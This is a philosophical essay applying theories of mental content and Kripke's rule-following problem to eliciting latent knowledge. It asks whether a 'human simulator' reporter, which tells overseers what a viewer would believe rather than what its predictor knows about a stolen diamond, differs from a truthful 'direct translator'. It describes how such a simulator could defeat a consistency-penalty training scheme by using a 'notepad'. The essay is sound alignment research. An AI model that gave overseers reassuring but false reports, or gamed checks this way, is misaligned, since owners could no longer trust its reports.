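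Pietroski points out that the kimu would join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Philosophers on both sides can predict this, because it follows from what causes B and what the kimu do when they are in state B. Similarly, the owner could predict the simulator's answer about the undetectable theft by knowing that the answer depends only on the footage and the actions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière write in their later post that a good theory of content for neural networks should help us predict what happens when we intervene on a network's states. Shea's theory may do better than the others by this standard, because it requires us to work out how the states produce successful behaviour. But once we know that, adding a claim about content may not improve the prediction.

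Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises a more general doubt about whether history can matter to behaviour. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the particles there form an exact physical copy of Davidson. His friends can't tell the difference. On standard teleosemantic theories, the copy has no beliefs, because nothing in it has a history of selection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same conclusion about a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would give identical answers, but the untrained model's states wouldn't represent anything. Even brief further training could begin to change this.

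Many people find the verdict on Swampman hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions may be wrong, as someone in 1700 would have been wrong to think there could be water without H₂O. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. Other philosophers define functions without much reference to the past. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favours Shea's approach, which keeps a role for history but doesn't require biological evolution. Whichever reply is best, a copy of the simulator made by chance would miss the same thefts as the original.

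Two reporters could also have different histories and identical weights without any such coincidence. Suppose two teams train reporters on the same 1,000 videos, with the same starting weights, settings and random choices. One team's labellers watch the videos, and the other's open the vault and look. None of the videos would fool a viewer, so both teams produce the same labels and end up with the same weights. If what an answer means depends on what explains the reward, one reporter's "Yes" could be about what a viewer would think and the other's about the diamond. Yet both would give the same answer in the undetectable theft, and examining the weights could not tell them apart.

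The difference in history would matter if the teams kept training on videos that included undetectable thefts. Labellers who watched the footage would write "Yes", those who opened the vault would write "No", and the reporters would begin to diverge. The owner could predict this by finding out how each team gets its labels, without deciding what either reporter's states mean.

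## Does the answer depend on the diamond or on what looks like one?

Jerry Fodor argued that a frog's history can't settle what its signals mean, and he developed a theory of content that ignores history. On his theory, a state's content depends on what can cause the state now, and on which of those causal links depend on others. The two teams' reporters are identical, so on this theory their "Yes" would mean the same thing in the same vault, however each team got its labels.

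### Horses and dark nights

Fodor named the disjunction problem and discussed it in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Suppose the symbol "horse" in someone's mind is caused both by horses and by a cow in a dark field. If the symbol means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow in a dark field", so the person makes no mistake in applying it to the cow.

We can't discount cows just because they rarely cause the symbol. Robert Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that we can always make a link reliable by describing the occasion in enough detail. For example, this cow, at this distance and in this darkness, would cause the symbol every time.

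The human simulator raises the same puzzle. A diamond in the vault causes it to answer "Yes", and so does a fake that no human could detect. Why should "Yes" mean "diamond" and not "diamond or undetectable fake"? If it meant the second, the simulator would be right in all four cases in the table, including the undetectable theft. But its answer wouldn't tell the owner whether the vault holds a diamond or a fake, which the owner needs to know.

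One response is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. In daylight only horses cause "horse", and when nobody has touched the camera only a diamond causes "Yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Fodor. The symbol might mean "horse in good light" instead of "horse". Even if it does mean "horse" in good light, we need a reason why it keeps that meaning in the dark, where both animals cause it. Similarly, "Yes" might mean "diamond" until someone tampers with the camera and "diamond or convincing fake" from then on.

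### Dretske's learning period

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) summarises a different way of picking out the causes that count, taken from his 1981 book. He compares brain states with blue ink on a map. The ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that water is there, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such a role to a brain state, so Dretske thinks the state acquires one during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, with feedback, until a state in the child's brain responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means "bird", and it is false.

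But a state can carry many pieces of information during learning. Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If the labels, the labellers' opinions, the footage and the diamond all match perfectly in training, a reporter's "Yes" carries information about all of them.

Dretske considers a similar problem with a child who is learning about water. Everything the child learns to call water also contains oxygen atoms, but Dretske says the child's new state doesn't mean "oxygen" because the child has become sensitive to water and not to oxygen. We could show this by testing the child with rust or air. The equivalent test for a reporter is the undetectable theft. The simulator still says "Yes" in that case, which shows that it has become sensitive to the footage, so on this reading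 its "Yes" was never about the diamond.

By the same reasoning, the child who says "bird" on seeing an aeroplane may have become sensitive to birds and aeroplanes, and so have made no mistake. Fodor (1984) raised an objection of this kind in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. Suppose a student learns a symbol from dogs alone and, after training, mistakes a fox for a dog. If the fox had appeared just before training ended, the student would have used the symbol for it then too. The training therefore supports "dog or fox" as the symbol's meaning just as well as "dog".

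Fodor turned this into a dilemma in *A Theory of Content* (1990). If a fox would have caused the symbol during the learning period, the symbol's content includes foxes. If not, we have no reason to think a fox would cause it later, and the student never makes the mistake the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor doesn't let Dretske rely on the fact that a teacher would have corrected the student about the fox, because that would explain the symbol's meaning by the teacher's thoughts, which need explaining too.

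Fodor also complained that no clear line separates learning from what comes after it. Developers can draw one for a reporter by freezing its weights, but this makes the dilemma worse. A frozen reporter gives the same answer to the same input, apart from any randomness in how it chooses words, so deployment changes only which inputs it receives. A simulator that accepts an undetectable fake in its first week of use would have accepted the same fake on the last day of training.

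Someone teaching a child can tell a dog from a fox, but the reporter's teacher, a labeller who watches only the footage, can't tell a diamond from an undetectable fake. If such a fake had appeared in training, the labeller would have approved the simulator's "Yes" and marked the translator's "No" as a mistake. So even if we let Dretske count the corrections a teacher would have made, they favour "diamond or undetectable fake" over "diamond".

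### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares causal links instead of periods. Horses cause the symbol "horse", and cows cause it on dark nights only because they look like horses. The link from cows depends on the link from horses, but not the other way round. If horses didn't cause the symbol, cows wouldn't either. But if the person learned to recognise cows in the dark, cows would stop causing the symbol and horses would still cause it.

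In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol "X" means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If things that are not Xs actually cause "X"s, because of the kind of thing they are, then their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s.
3. This dependence is *synchronic*: breaking the link from Xs would break the other links at the same moment.

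Requiring the dependence to be synchronic excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". For a reporter, the order in which training introduced diamonds and fakes therefore makes no difference. Fodor also wanted content to be *robust*, so that a symbol keeps its meaning when other things cause it. For example, a question about what Fido is can make someone think of dogs when no dog or fox is present.

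These conditions are sufficient, but a state that fails them might still get its content in some other way. Causal theorists usually say this about the symbol for addition, since no one can causally interact with the addition function.

### Breaking one link at a time

Fodor's theory requires causes to come before their effects, so we assume the owner asks whether the diamond is in the room now rather than whether it will be there tomorrow. In the simulator, the diamond affects the footage, the footage affects a simulated human verdict, and the verdict produces the answer. A fake also affects the footage, and the later steps follow in the same way. We can test which links depend on which by breaking the chain in different places.

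| What we change | Would a real diamond still cause "Yes"? | Would a fake still cause "Yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Real diamonds no longer look right on camera | No | Yes |
| Fakes no longer look right on camera | Yes | No |
| Footage no longer affects the simulated verdict | No | No |

The diamond's link to "Yes" and the fake's link can each survive without the other, and a break in the part they share destroys both, so neither depends asymmetrically on the other. If "Yes" meant "diamond", the fake's link would depend on the diamond's but not the reverse.

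In *Covariance II*, Cummins finds the same pattern in a person who takes shrews for mice because both look mousey. To get Fodor's result, we have to break the shrews' link at the shrews, by supposing the person learns to tell the animals apart, but break the mice's link at the mousey look. If we break both at the animals or both at the look, the asymmetry disappears. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against using a different rule for each link, but he finds it hard to believe that something so contrived could explain why a thought is about mice.

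If the fake must always match the diamond perfectly, the two links become inseparable. The encyclopedia's example is jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. For those people, anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. On Fodor's conditions, the thought couldn't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". It couldn't mean "jade" either, because the link from jade would depend on the links from the two minerals as much as they depended on it. By the same argument, the simulator's "Yes" would mean neither "diamond" nor "diamond or undetectable fake".

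Asymmetric dependence works better if we suppose instead that "Yes" means the footage would reassure a human viewer. If reassuring footage stopped causing "Yes", diamonds and fakes would stop causing it too. But reassuring footage would still cause "Yes" even if real diamonds no longer looked right on camera. So the links from diamonds and fakes to "Yes" depend on the link from reassuring footage, which doesn't depend on either of them. On this account, "Yes" seems to mean "looks safe to a human", which is what we would expect a simulator's answer to mean.

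But suppose human viewers learn about the fake screen, and footage of that kind no longer reassures them. The simulator's weights haven't changed, so it runs its old simulation and still answers "Yes". The link between what reassures actual people and the simulator's "Yes" therefore depends on the simulated verdict inside the network, which can produce a "Yes" whatever people now think. If we apply the theory strictly, the simulator's "Yes" means only that its simulated verdict is "Yes".

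In the translator, the causal chain runs from the diamond through the sensors to a variable in the predictor that tracks the diamond's location, and from there to the answer. A fake that fools only people doesn't cause "Yes", because that variable reflects the theft. There is then no link from the fake to "Yes" that must depend on the link from the diamond, so "diamond or undetectable fake" is no longer a serious rival to "diamond". Fodor's conditions therefore treat the two reporters differently on this point.

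But the translator's content also shifts from the diamond to the predictor's variable. The variable would still affect the answer if diamonds no longer affected the sensors, whereas diamonds would not affect the answer if the link between the variable and the answer were broken. So "Yes" would mean that the predictor's variable has the value "in the room", which would be true even when a thief had fooled the predictor. An honest but false answer would then be impossible, though Friedl and colleagues' definitions allow one.

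### Many routes and one bottleneck

Fodor saw that if dogs could cause the symbol "dog" only through one pattern on the retina, his conditions would make the symbol mean the pattern. He replied in *A Theory of Content* that a dog can cause the symbol by many routes, such as its look, its bark or someone's remark about it, so the link from dogs to the symbol doesn't depend on any particular route. Like Dretske, he added that people can always learn new ones.

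The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this only changes the problem. The link from dogs to the symbol can survive the loss of the doggish look, and the link from the doggish look to the symbol can survive a change in how dogs look. Then there is no link on which all the others depend, so the conditions give the symbol no meaning. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) also challenges Fodor's reasons for thinking that his theory avoids proximal content.

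Fodor's reply works for the sensors in the vault, since the owner can always add more. But the simulator combines everything the sensors detect into one simulated verdict, which alone determines what the reporter says, so adding sensors doesn't create a route around it. The translator has a similar bottleneck if the predictor represents the diamond's location in a single variable, although a real predictor might spread that information over many.

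Someone defending Fodor could object that we have been interpreting the wrong thing. In a person, perhaps the bottleneck is itself the symbol "dog", and the theory should explain what that symbol means. We should then ask what the predictor's variable and the simulated verdict mean, instead of the word on the screen. For the translator, the answer might well be "diamond", since the predictor's variable responds to diamonds by many routes.

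But Fodor's theory would also let the simulator's word "diamond" refer to the diamond. The simulator runs a viewer's inference, so its verdict depends on the same things as the belief of a viewer who has only the footage. Under Fodor's conditions, then, the verdict is about the footage only if the viewer's belief is too. If the belief is about the diamond, so is the verdict, and the simulator is mistaken about the theft in the same way as the viewer. A theory that works for people therefore does little to distinguish a good simulation of a person from a translator.

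### Testing the dependence

We can only imagine breaking most of these links in a person, but in a network, someone who had found the relevant variables could change them and watch the output. Finding them is a separate problem. Suppose the diamond has been stolen undetectably, and someone changes the predictor's variable from "stolen" to "in the room" without changing the footage. The translator's answer should change from "No" to "Yes", while the simulator answers "Yes" both times. The owner would then know which variable the answer depends on, and could act on that without a theory of content.

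Editing the network's internals doesn't test the links between the diamond and the sensors, which are outside the network. To test those links, someone has to stage scenes in the vault, and they can stage only tricks that people already know about.

Tests of this kind can also misjudge what a predictor knows. A predictor that observes the first domino in a row fall, and knows that nothing will get in the way, surely knows that the last domino will fall. Yet if someone reached in and held up the last domino, leaving everything before it unchanged, the predictor would still predict a fall. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people know something only if they wouldn't have believed it had it been false. The predictor fails that test if we make its belief false by reaching in. A better test might use conditional probability and measure how often the predictor predicts a fall in cases where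 the last domino stays up. But a high correlation in training may not last once the system is in use, which is the owner's original problem.

Editing a network also raises a standard objection to Fodor. Microelectrodes in the right places could presumably cause almost any brain state, including one that dogs cause, and they would do so even if dogs couldn't. Their effect wouldn't depend on the link from dogs, so the state wouldn't meet Fodor's conditions for meaning "dog". Most people never have electrodes in their brains, but researchers edit networks' activations all the time. If we apply the conditions literally, an experimenter who sets a reporter's state directly to test what it means stops the state from meeting those conditions.

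The philosopher Robert Rupert avoids this by counting only the causes that a system has actually met. On his *Best Test Theory*, which covers only natural kinds such as animals and minerals, a symbol means the kind that most efficiently causes it. Suppose a simulator meets 950 real diamonds and answers "Yes" to 931, because poor light makes it doubt the others. It also meets 10 undetectable fakes and answers "Yes" to all of them. Diamonds cause a "Yes" 98% of the time and fakes 100%, so on efficiency alone "Yes" would mean "undetectable fake". Rupert can still say that it means "diamond", because fakes presumably aren't a natural kind. But that fact about minerals would hold whichever reporter was answering.

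Other critics suspect that Fodor's account is circular. On his account, foxes can cause a certain pattern of firing in the brain only because dogs can. The obvious reason is that the pattern means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

Cummins makes a related point with the story of Broomhilda, whose tribe needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, so she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Nobody would have trained her on shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she wouldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Neither link is more basic, yet Cummins thinks her symbol clearly means "mouse". Fodor would reply that only her present dispositions count, which Cummins finds rather ad hoc. Similarly, developers unwilling to risk a real diamond might train a reporter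 on glass copies, and looking only at its present dispositions would ignore that they trained it to report on real diamonds.

Some remaining ambiguity about what an answer refers to would be harmless. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan observes that the relations used in informational and teleological theories connect a thought to a cow's undetached parts as well as to the cow. Nobody can steal a diamond and leave its undetached parts behind, so the owner doesn't need to know which of the two an answer refers to. The owner only needs to rule out contents that could still be true after a theft.

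### Penalising inconsistent answers

One proposal for ELK builds tests of this sort into training. It starts from the idea that a model corresponds to the world if changes to the model have the same consequences as matching changes to the world. For instance, raising the air pressure at one point in a computer model of a hurricane should affect the rest of the model much as the same change would affect the real storm. We might therefore find the predictor's model of the diamond by looking for a part of the network that responds to changes as people expect a diamond to.

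This fails when a network reasons about a situation instead of just simulating it forward in time. If the predictor infers a theft from an empty pedestal, the later event affects its estimate of the earlier one, so the causal order inside the network is the reverse of the order in the vault.

A more careful version compares the reporter's answers instead of the network's machinery. The reporter must be able to answer questions and also to edit the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if something were different, such as the diamond being gone. It answers each question separately by examining the predictor, without being told which edits are in force or what it answered before. Training penalises the reporter if its answers with and without random edits don't fit together as people's understanding of cause and effect would suggest. People may be wrong about causes, so the penalty is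 averaged over several causal models, weighted by how likely people think each one is.

A simple human simulator would do badly. If the edit removes the diamond from behind a fake screen, the footage stays the same, so the simulator still answers "Yes" when the supposition requires "No".

But a slightly more elaborate simulator can pass by using one section of the predictor as a notepad. When people ask it to suppose that the diamond is gone, it writes this on the notepad and leaves most of the predictor unchanged. To answer a question, it reads the notepad and works out what a person would say under that supposition. Its answers are then as consistent as a person's, but they still don't use the predictor's information about the actual diamond. An inspector might become suspicious because this reporter always reads the same part of the predictor, while a translator would read different parts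 for different questions. The proposal leaves open how to turn that clue into a penalty.

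## Is there a fact about which rule a trained reporter follows?

Dretske and Fodor looked for a fact that gives a state one content rather than another. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who argues that no such fact exists, even about a person doing simple sums.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

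x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done so far fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5 to be consistent with your past use. The number 57 isn't important, since everyone has some limit above which they have never added.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but if it is false, some fact about you should refute it. You might remember telling yourself "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic can ask what you meant by "plus" then. You might have learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can ask the same question about the words of the rule.

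We can put the two reporters in the same form:

simulator's answer = translator's answer in cases 1 to 3, and "Yes" in case 4.

The labelled videos correspond to the sums done so far, and the undetectable theft corresponds to 68 + 57.

### What the weights settle

This comparison conflates two problems. In *underdetermination*, there is a fact about which function the reporter learned, but we can't determine it from the data. In *indeterminacy*, there is no such fact. Kripke's sceptic argues for indeterminacy. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic assumes that your memory and arithmetic are perfect, and still asks what makes it true that you meant plus.

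A trained reporter's frozen weights determine how it responds to every input, so there is a fact about which function it learned. That function determines what the reporter would print in an undetectable theft, even if nobody has ever run it on one.

Experiments on addition show the difference between the two problems. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports what it calls a quus found by training. Machines that learned binary addition from inputs of up to 10 symbols added correctly at those lengths, but scored only 72% to 83% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Training on inputs of up to 20 symbols almost eliminated the errors on longer inputs.

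Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found a similar failure in language models. Their models added almost perfectly up to the number of digits they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. None of six remedies from earlier research removed the collapse, though many postponed it. Barman, Naim and Asher use Kripke's argument to conclude that success on a new test set can't show that a model has learned a rule, because the test set is only another finite list of examples.

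That is a good argument about underdetermination, but the collapse is not evidence of indeterminacy. Running the models on longer sums showed that they weren't computing addition, so there was a fact about what they were computing.

The vault's owner has a harder task than someone testing a rule for addition, because a calculator can check a longer sum but nobody watching the footage can label an undetectable theft. The reporter might also follow neither rule consistently, answering "No" in 60 undetectable thefts and "Yes" in another 40. Its weights would determine all 100 answers, but neither "translator" nor "simulator" would describe it well.

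### Kripke on machines

Kripke didn't think machines were an answer to the sceptic. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) sets out Kripke's reasons, drawing on a lecture Kripke gave in 1984.

Kripke first points out that real machines break down, and that they have limited storage, so none can multiply every pair of numbers. Burgess illustrates the storage problem with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some limit N, and zero otherwise. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever give the machine, what makes it a multiplier and not a nultiplier?

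We might reply that the machine *would* give the product if it had enough storage and never malfunctioned. Kripke's third point, which Burgess considers the most important, is that what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is supposed to be running. A stuck gear is a fault in an adding machine but might be a working part of a machine for quaddition. Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle, in which we have to discount a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but need to know the function to tell which events are breakdowns.

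In practice, we find out which rule a machine follows by asking its designer. But then the designer's intention, which is outside the machine, settles the question. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that natural selection can't take the designer's place for the brain, because for any program it might have favoured, there is another with equal survival value.

Several readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could open the machine and see what it would do with new inputs. Another reader replied by asking what a circuit is doing when it turns 0101 and 1010 into 1111. It might be adding 5 and 10 in binary, or writing a 1 wherever either input has a 1. More tests would distinguish the two, but they wouldn't show whether a high voltage stands for 1 or for 0. That is a convention, and reversing it turns an "and" circuit into an "or" circuit.

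Other philosophers reject Kripke's argument. Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) argues that the standard account of physical computation can answer it without circularity. Baker's *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009) argues that malfunctions are real features of artefacts and do not exist only in our concepts.

Much of Kripke's argument doesn't affect the choice between the two reporters. Limited capacity is irrelevant because the input for an undetectable theft needn't be larger than the input for an ordinary one. Breakdowns are a minor problem, because someone who suspects a faulty chip can run the same weights on another computer. Kripke could ask what makes the second computer a working one, but that doubt would apply equally to a translator and a simulator. The conventions for reading the output aren't in dispute either, since the screen displays an English word.

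His point about malfunction still holds. In the undetectable theft, "Yes" is an error if the reporter is supposed to translate, and correct if it is supposed to simulate. The weights determine that it will answer "Yes", but not whether it is supposed to translate or simulate. If the designers' intentions decide the matter, every reporter they build is supposed to translate, and a simulator is a malfunctioning translator. But the designers may not be the only people whose intentions count. The labellers, for example, might have understood their job as describing what the footage shows. In a later paper, *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, Buechner asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate its function, and leaves the question open.

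*Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) similarly distinguishes between a neural network following a rule and merely fitting one. For example, someone who walks silently through a cemetery may be showing respect or may have a sore throat. We can learn from the weights which rules a reporter's answers fit. The main replies to Kripke's sceptic are attempts to explain what following a rule requires beyond fitting it.

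### Dispositions

One reply is that you mean plus because you are disposed to answer with the sum. On this view, a reporter's answers mean whatever fits the function it computes, and its weights determine that function.

If a reporter's dispositions determined which rule it follows, it could never be wrong. Kripke raises this problem for people. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. We would say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing a function that leaves out the carrying. Likewise, the simulator's "Yes" would be a correct report of what a viewer would think.

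Perhaps the rule someone follows depends on what she would answer in better conditions. Simon Blackburn compares a person who can't add enormous numbers with a glass that will never reach the star Alpha Centauri but would still break if someone struck it there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, while the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she is capable of becoming world champion. A similar objection applies to the claim that the simulator really means the diamond because it would answer "No" if the person it simulates knew about the fake screen, since it would then be a different simulator.

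Jared Warren's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, requires much less idealisation. Someone means addition if, in normal situations, the share of her answers that differ from the correct sum tends towards zero as she answers more problems. Situations are normal when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with her thinking.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the simulator's cases is an undetectable theft. In the long run, about 0.1% of its answers will be wrong about the diamond, but possibly none will differ from a viewer's verdict. On Warren's account, its "Yes" therefore seems to be about the verdict. A translator has a similar problem if its predictor misses some thefts, because its answers will fit the predictor's state better than they fit the diamond.

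We could avoid this by counting undetectable tampering as abnormal, but a fake screen, unlike drink or exhaustion, interferes with the camera's view and leaves the network working as usual. If we exclude it because it leads to a wrong answer, we have already assumed that the answer is about the diamond. The encyclopedia makes the same objection more generally, that it is hard to see how Warren could define normal situations so that they rule out every quus-like function without mentioning what the person means.

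### Natural properties and simple functions

David Lewis thought the sceptic's puzzle had a naive solution, which is that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, and quadding them isn't. He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that share them really are alike. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition needs an extra clause. On this view, if several meanings fit a speaker's use equally well, the most natural of them is the right one. Burgess compares this to cutting a crystal, where a few taps on the surface can split the whole stone because it breaks along a plane that was already there.

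Being a diamond is presumably more natural than being something that would convince a human viewer. So if only the reporter's past answers count as use, "Yes" would mean that the diamond is in the room, whether the direct translator or the simulator said it. But if use also includes how the reporter is disposed to answer, the simulator's "Yes" in the undetectable theft doesn't fit that meaning, and we would have to decide how badly a more natural meaning can fit the reporter's use and still be the right one.

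The simulator also differs from quus because quaddition needs an extra clause, while the simulator reports what a viewer would conclude in all four cases. We can describe it as a translator with an exception for undetectable thefts, but we can also describe the translator as a simulator with an exception for cases where the viewer is wrong. James Shaw defends a version of Lewis's solution without its metaphysics. He holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue from the clearly good answers we have given. The two reporters are an awkward case for his view because both continue uniformly from the first three cases.

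Naturalness differs from the preference for simple functions that developers can build into training, because Lewis's distinctions are supposed to belong to the world and not to depend on any human measure. Kripke considered simplicity as an answer to the sceptic and objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure. He also thought that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Developers can choose a measure, such as program length, but the simulator may then be simpler than the direct translator, as in the Game of Life example.

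A penalty on complexity affects which reporter training produces, while a preference for naturalness affects only how we should interpret the reporter afterwards. The two could conflict, since the penalty could produce a simulator while Lewis's principle still made its "Yes" mean, as intended, that the diamond is in the room. That answer would be false whenever a theft went undetected.

Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. This is a serious problem for applying Lewis's solution to addition, but less so for applying it to diamonds. Another common objection is that people know what they mean without first working out which properties are natural. That objection matters little here, because the owner isn't relying on the reporter to know what it means.

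### Meaning as a primitive fact

Some philosophers think we can't explain meaning in more basic terms, and that it is simply a fact that you mean plus. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the nature of the fact completely mysterious. Boghossian is more sympathetic, at least about thoughts. He argues that if there are determinate facts about meaning, the non-semantic facts can't fix them. Two reporters could then have the same weights, training and surroundings and still mean different things by "Yes", and the owner could not find out by any test which was which.

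Alexander Miller, who treats meaning as irreducible, thinks that to mean addition by "plus" is to intend to use the word in line with the standard for addition. He thinks people can have such intentions partly because they are human beings trained in a shared practice. It isn't clear that a reporter has any intentions.

Crispin Wright's work on intention suggests an account on which a person's own best judgement determines what she means. The owner could apply this account by asking the reporter whether its "Yes" is about the diamond or about what a viewer would think. But a simulator would say that it meant the diamond, because that is what a person would say.

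### The community's standard

Kripke's own solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, accepts that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means plus. Other people may still *say* that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. Even when she goes wrong, she should seem to be following their procedure. This practice is useful when, for example, we buy apples and want a grocer who counts as we do.

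Some recent work on AI takes up this idea. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) presents rule-following as a public practice with shared standards of correction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule for addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does.

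If agreement is the standard, the solution seems to favour the simulator. In the undetectable theft, every human rater answers "Yes", and so does the simulator. It also follows their procedure, since it reasons from the footage as they do. The translator answers "No" while the diamond appears to be in plain view, which may seem as bizarre to the raters as answering 5 to 68 + 57. From this case alone, they might well conclude that the translator doesn't understand "in the room".

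But labelling footage is only a small part of how people use these words. If the same raters are told that a robber put up a perfect screen and carried the diamond away, they will presumably say "No" when asked whether the diamond is still in the room. If they open the vault and find it empty, they will also take back their earlier "Yes" and say that they were wrong, not that the diamond was there until they opened the door. By these standards, the translator uses the words correctly and the simulator doesn't.

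The raters agree about what "in the room" means but are mistaken about which situation they are looking at, so their labels reflect both the meaning and the mistake. Kripke's solution therefore favours the simulator only if we treat the labels as the whole of the community's practice. Barman and colleagues make the related point that a speaker has to answer to ongoing correction, while a language model under test is measured only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements.

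Claudine Verheggen, who builds on Donald Davidson's work, thinks that speakers need to have communicated with someone else about a world they share, which gives them a way to settle disagreements, but that they don't need to share a community's standards. On this view, even if everyone else says "Yes", the translator's "No" could be the start of a disagreement rather than a misuse of words, and the owner could settle it by opening the vault.

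A theft that nobody will ever discover is harder for the communal solution, because nobody will correct the "Yes". Its defenders can still appeal to what people say about such thefts when someone describes them. The sceptic can reply that people have considered only finitely many descriptions, and that their answers so far also fit a deviant rule. Under that rule, a stolen diamond counts as gone only if the theft uses a method someone has already described. Kripke doesn't claim that any fact about the community rules out the deviant rule. Boghossian and others object that if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there are also none about whether people comply with Kripke's conditions for saying what someone means.

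This remaining doubt applies to all language, including the owner's instruction to keep the diamond in the room. It gives the owner no more reason to distrust one reporter than the other.

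## Can two reporters that behave alike differ in what they believe?

Kripke's sceptic demands a fact that makes someone mean addition by "plus", and rejects every candidate. Interpretationists credit people with the beliefs assigned by the best overall interpretation of everything they say and do. On this view, whether a translator and a simulator could share all their beliefs depends on what evidence the interpretation has to fit, and interpretationists disagree about that.

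### The interpreter's evidence

Donald Davidson imagined a *radical interpreter*, who has to understand a speaker without already knowing anything about their language or beliefs. The interpreter can observe only behaviour, above all which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. Davidson points out in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that this evidence can't include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. The interpreter therefore has to work out beliefs and meanings together.

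Suppose someone shouts the same word whenever a lion appears. Perhaps the word means "lion" and the speaker is right each time, or perhaps it means "giraffe" and the speaker keeps mistaking lions for giraffes. Davidson's *principle of charity* favours "lion", because under it an interpreter should read the speaker as consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards.

Daniel Dennett also relies on behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the hole, yet it helps us predict how the ring will balance. Similarly, a belief can be a real pattern in what someone does without being a separate thing in the head. If two interpretations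 made equally good sense of a system's whole history of behaviour, Dennett would say that no deeper fact decides between them.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter must work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, including facts about his inner parts, his history, and what would have caused what. Under Lewis's version of charity, we should also allow for bad luck by attributing to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. The interpretation must give Karl good reasons for what he does. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.

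Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only one of his kind. If a training method nearly always produced translators, we might have a reason to interpret an occasional simulator as a faulty translator.

Robert Williams (not the Williams of the Polish example) has a more recent version, which Chalmers (2025) summarises in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In this version, teleosemantics accounts for the content of perception and interpretation for the content of thought. On this view, two reporters could behave alike but have different beliefs because training had selected their inputs to track different things.

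### Reporters that agree only in training

An interpreter who saw only the training answers would have to interpret both reporters the same way. But interpretationists usually consider what a system would do as well as what it has done. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good interpretation should make predictions that are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive.

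Suppose an interpreter considers 10,000 possible situations, of which 100 are thefts that a viewer could not detect. One hypothesis is that the reporter believes what the predictor's evidence shows about the diamond, and says so. If the predictor never misses a theft, this hypothesis matches all 10,000 of the translator's answers but only 9,900 of the simulator's. The hypothesis that the reporter says what a viewer would think matches all 10,000 of the simulator's answers. The two reporters therefore have different best interpretations, although they gave the same answers throughout training.

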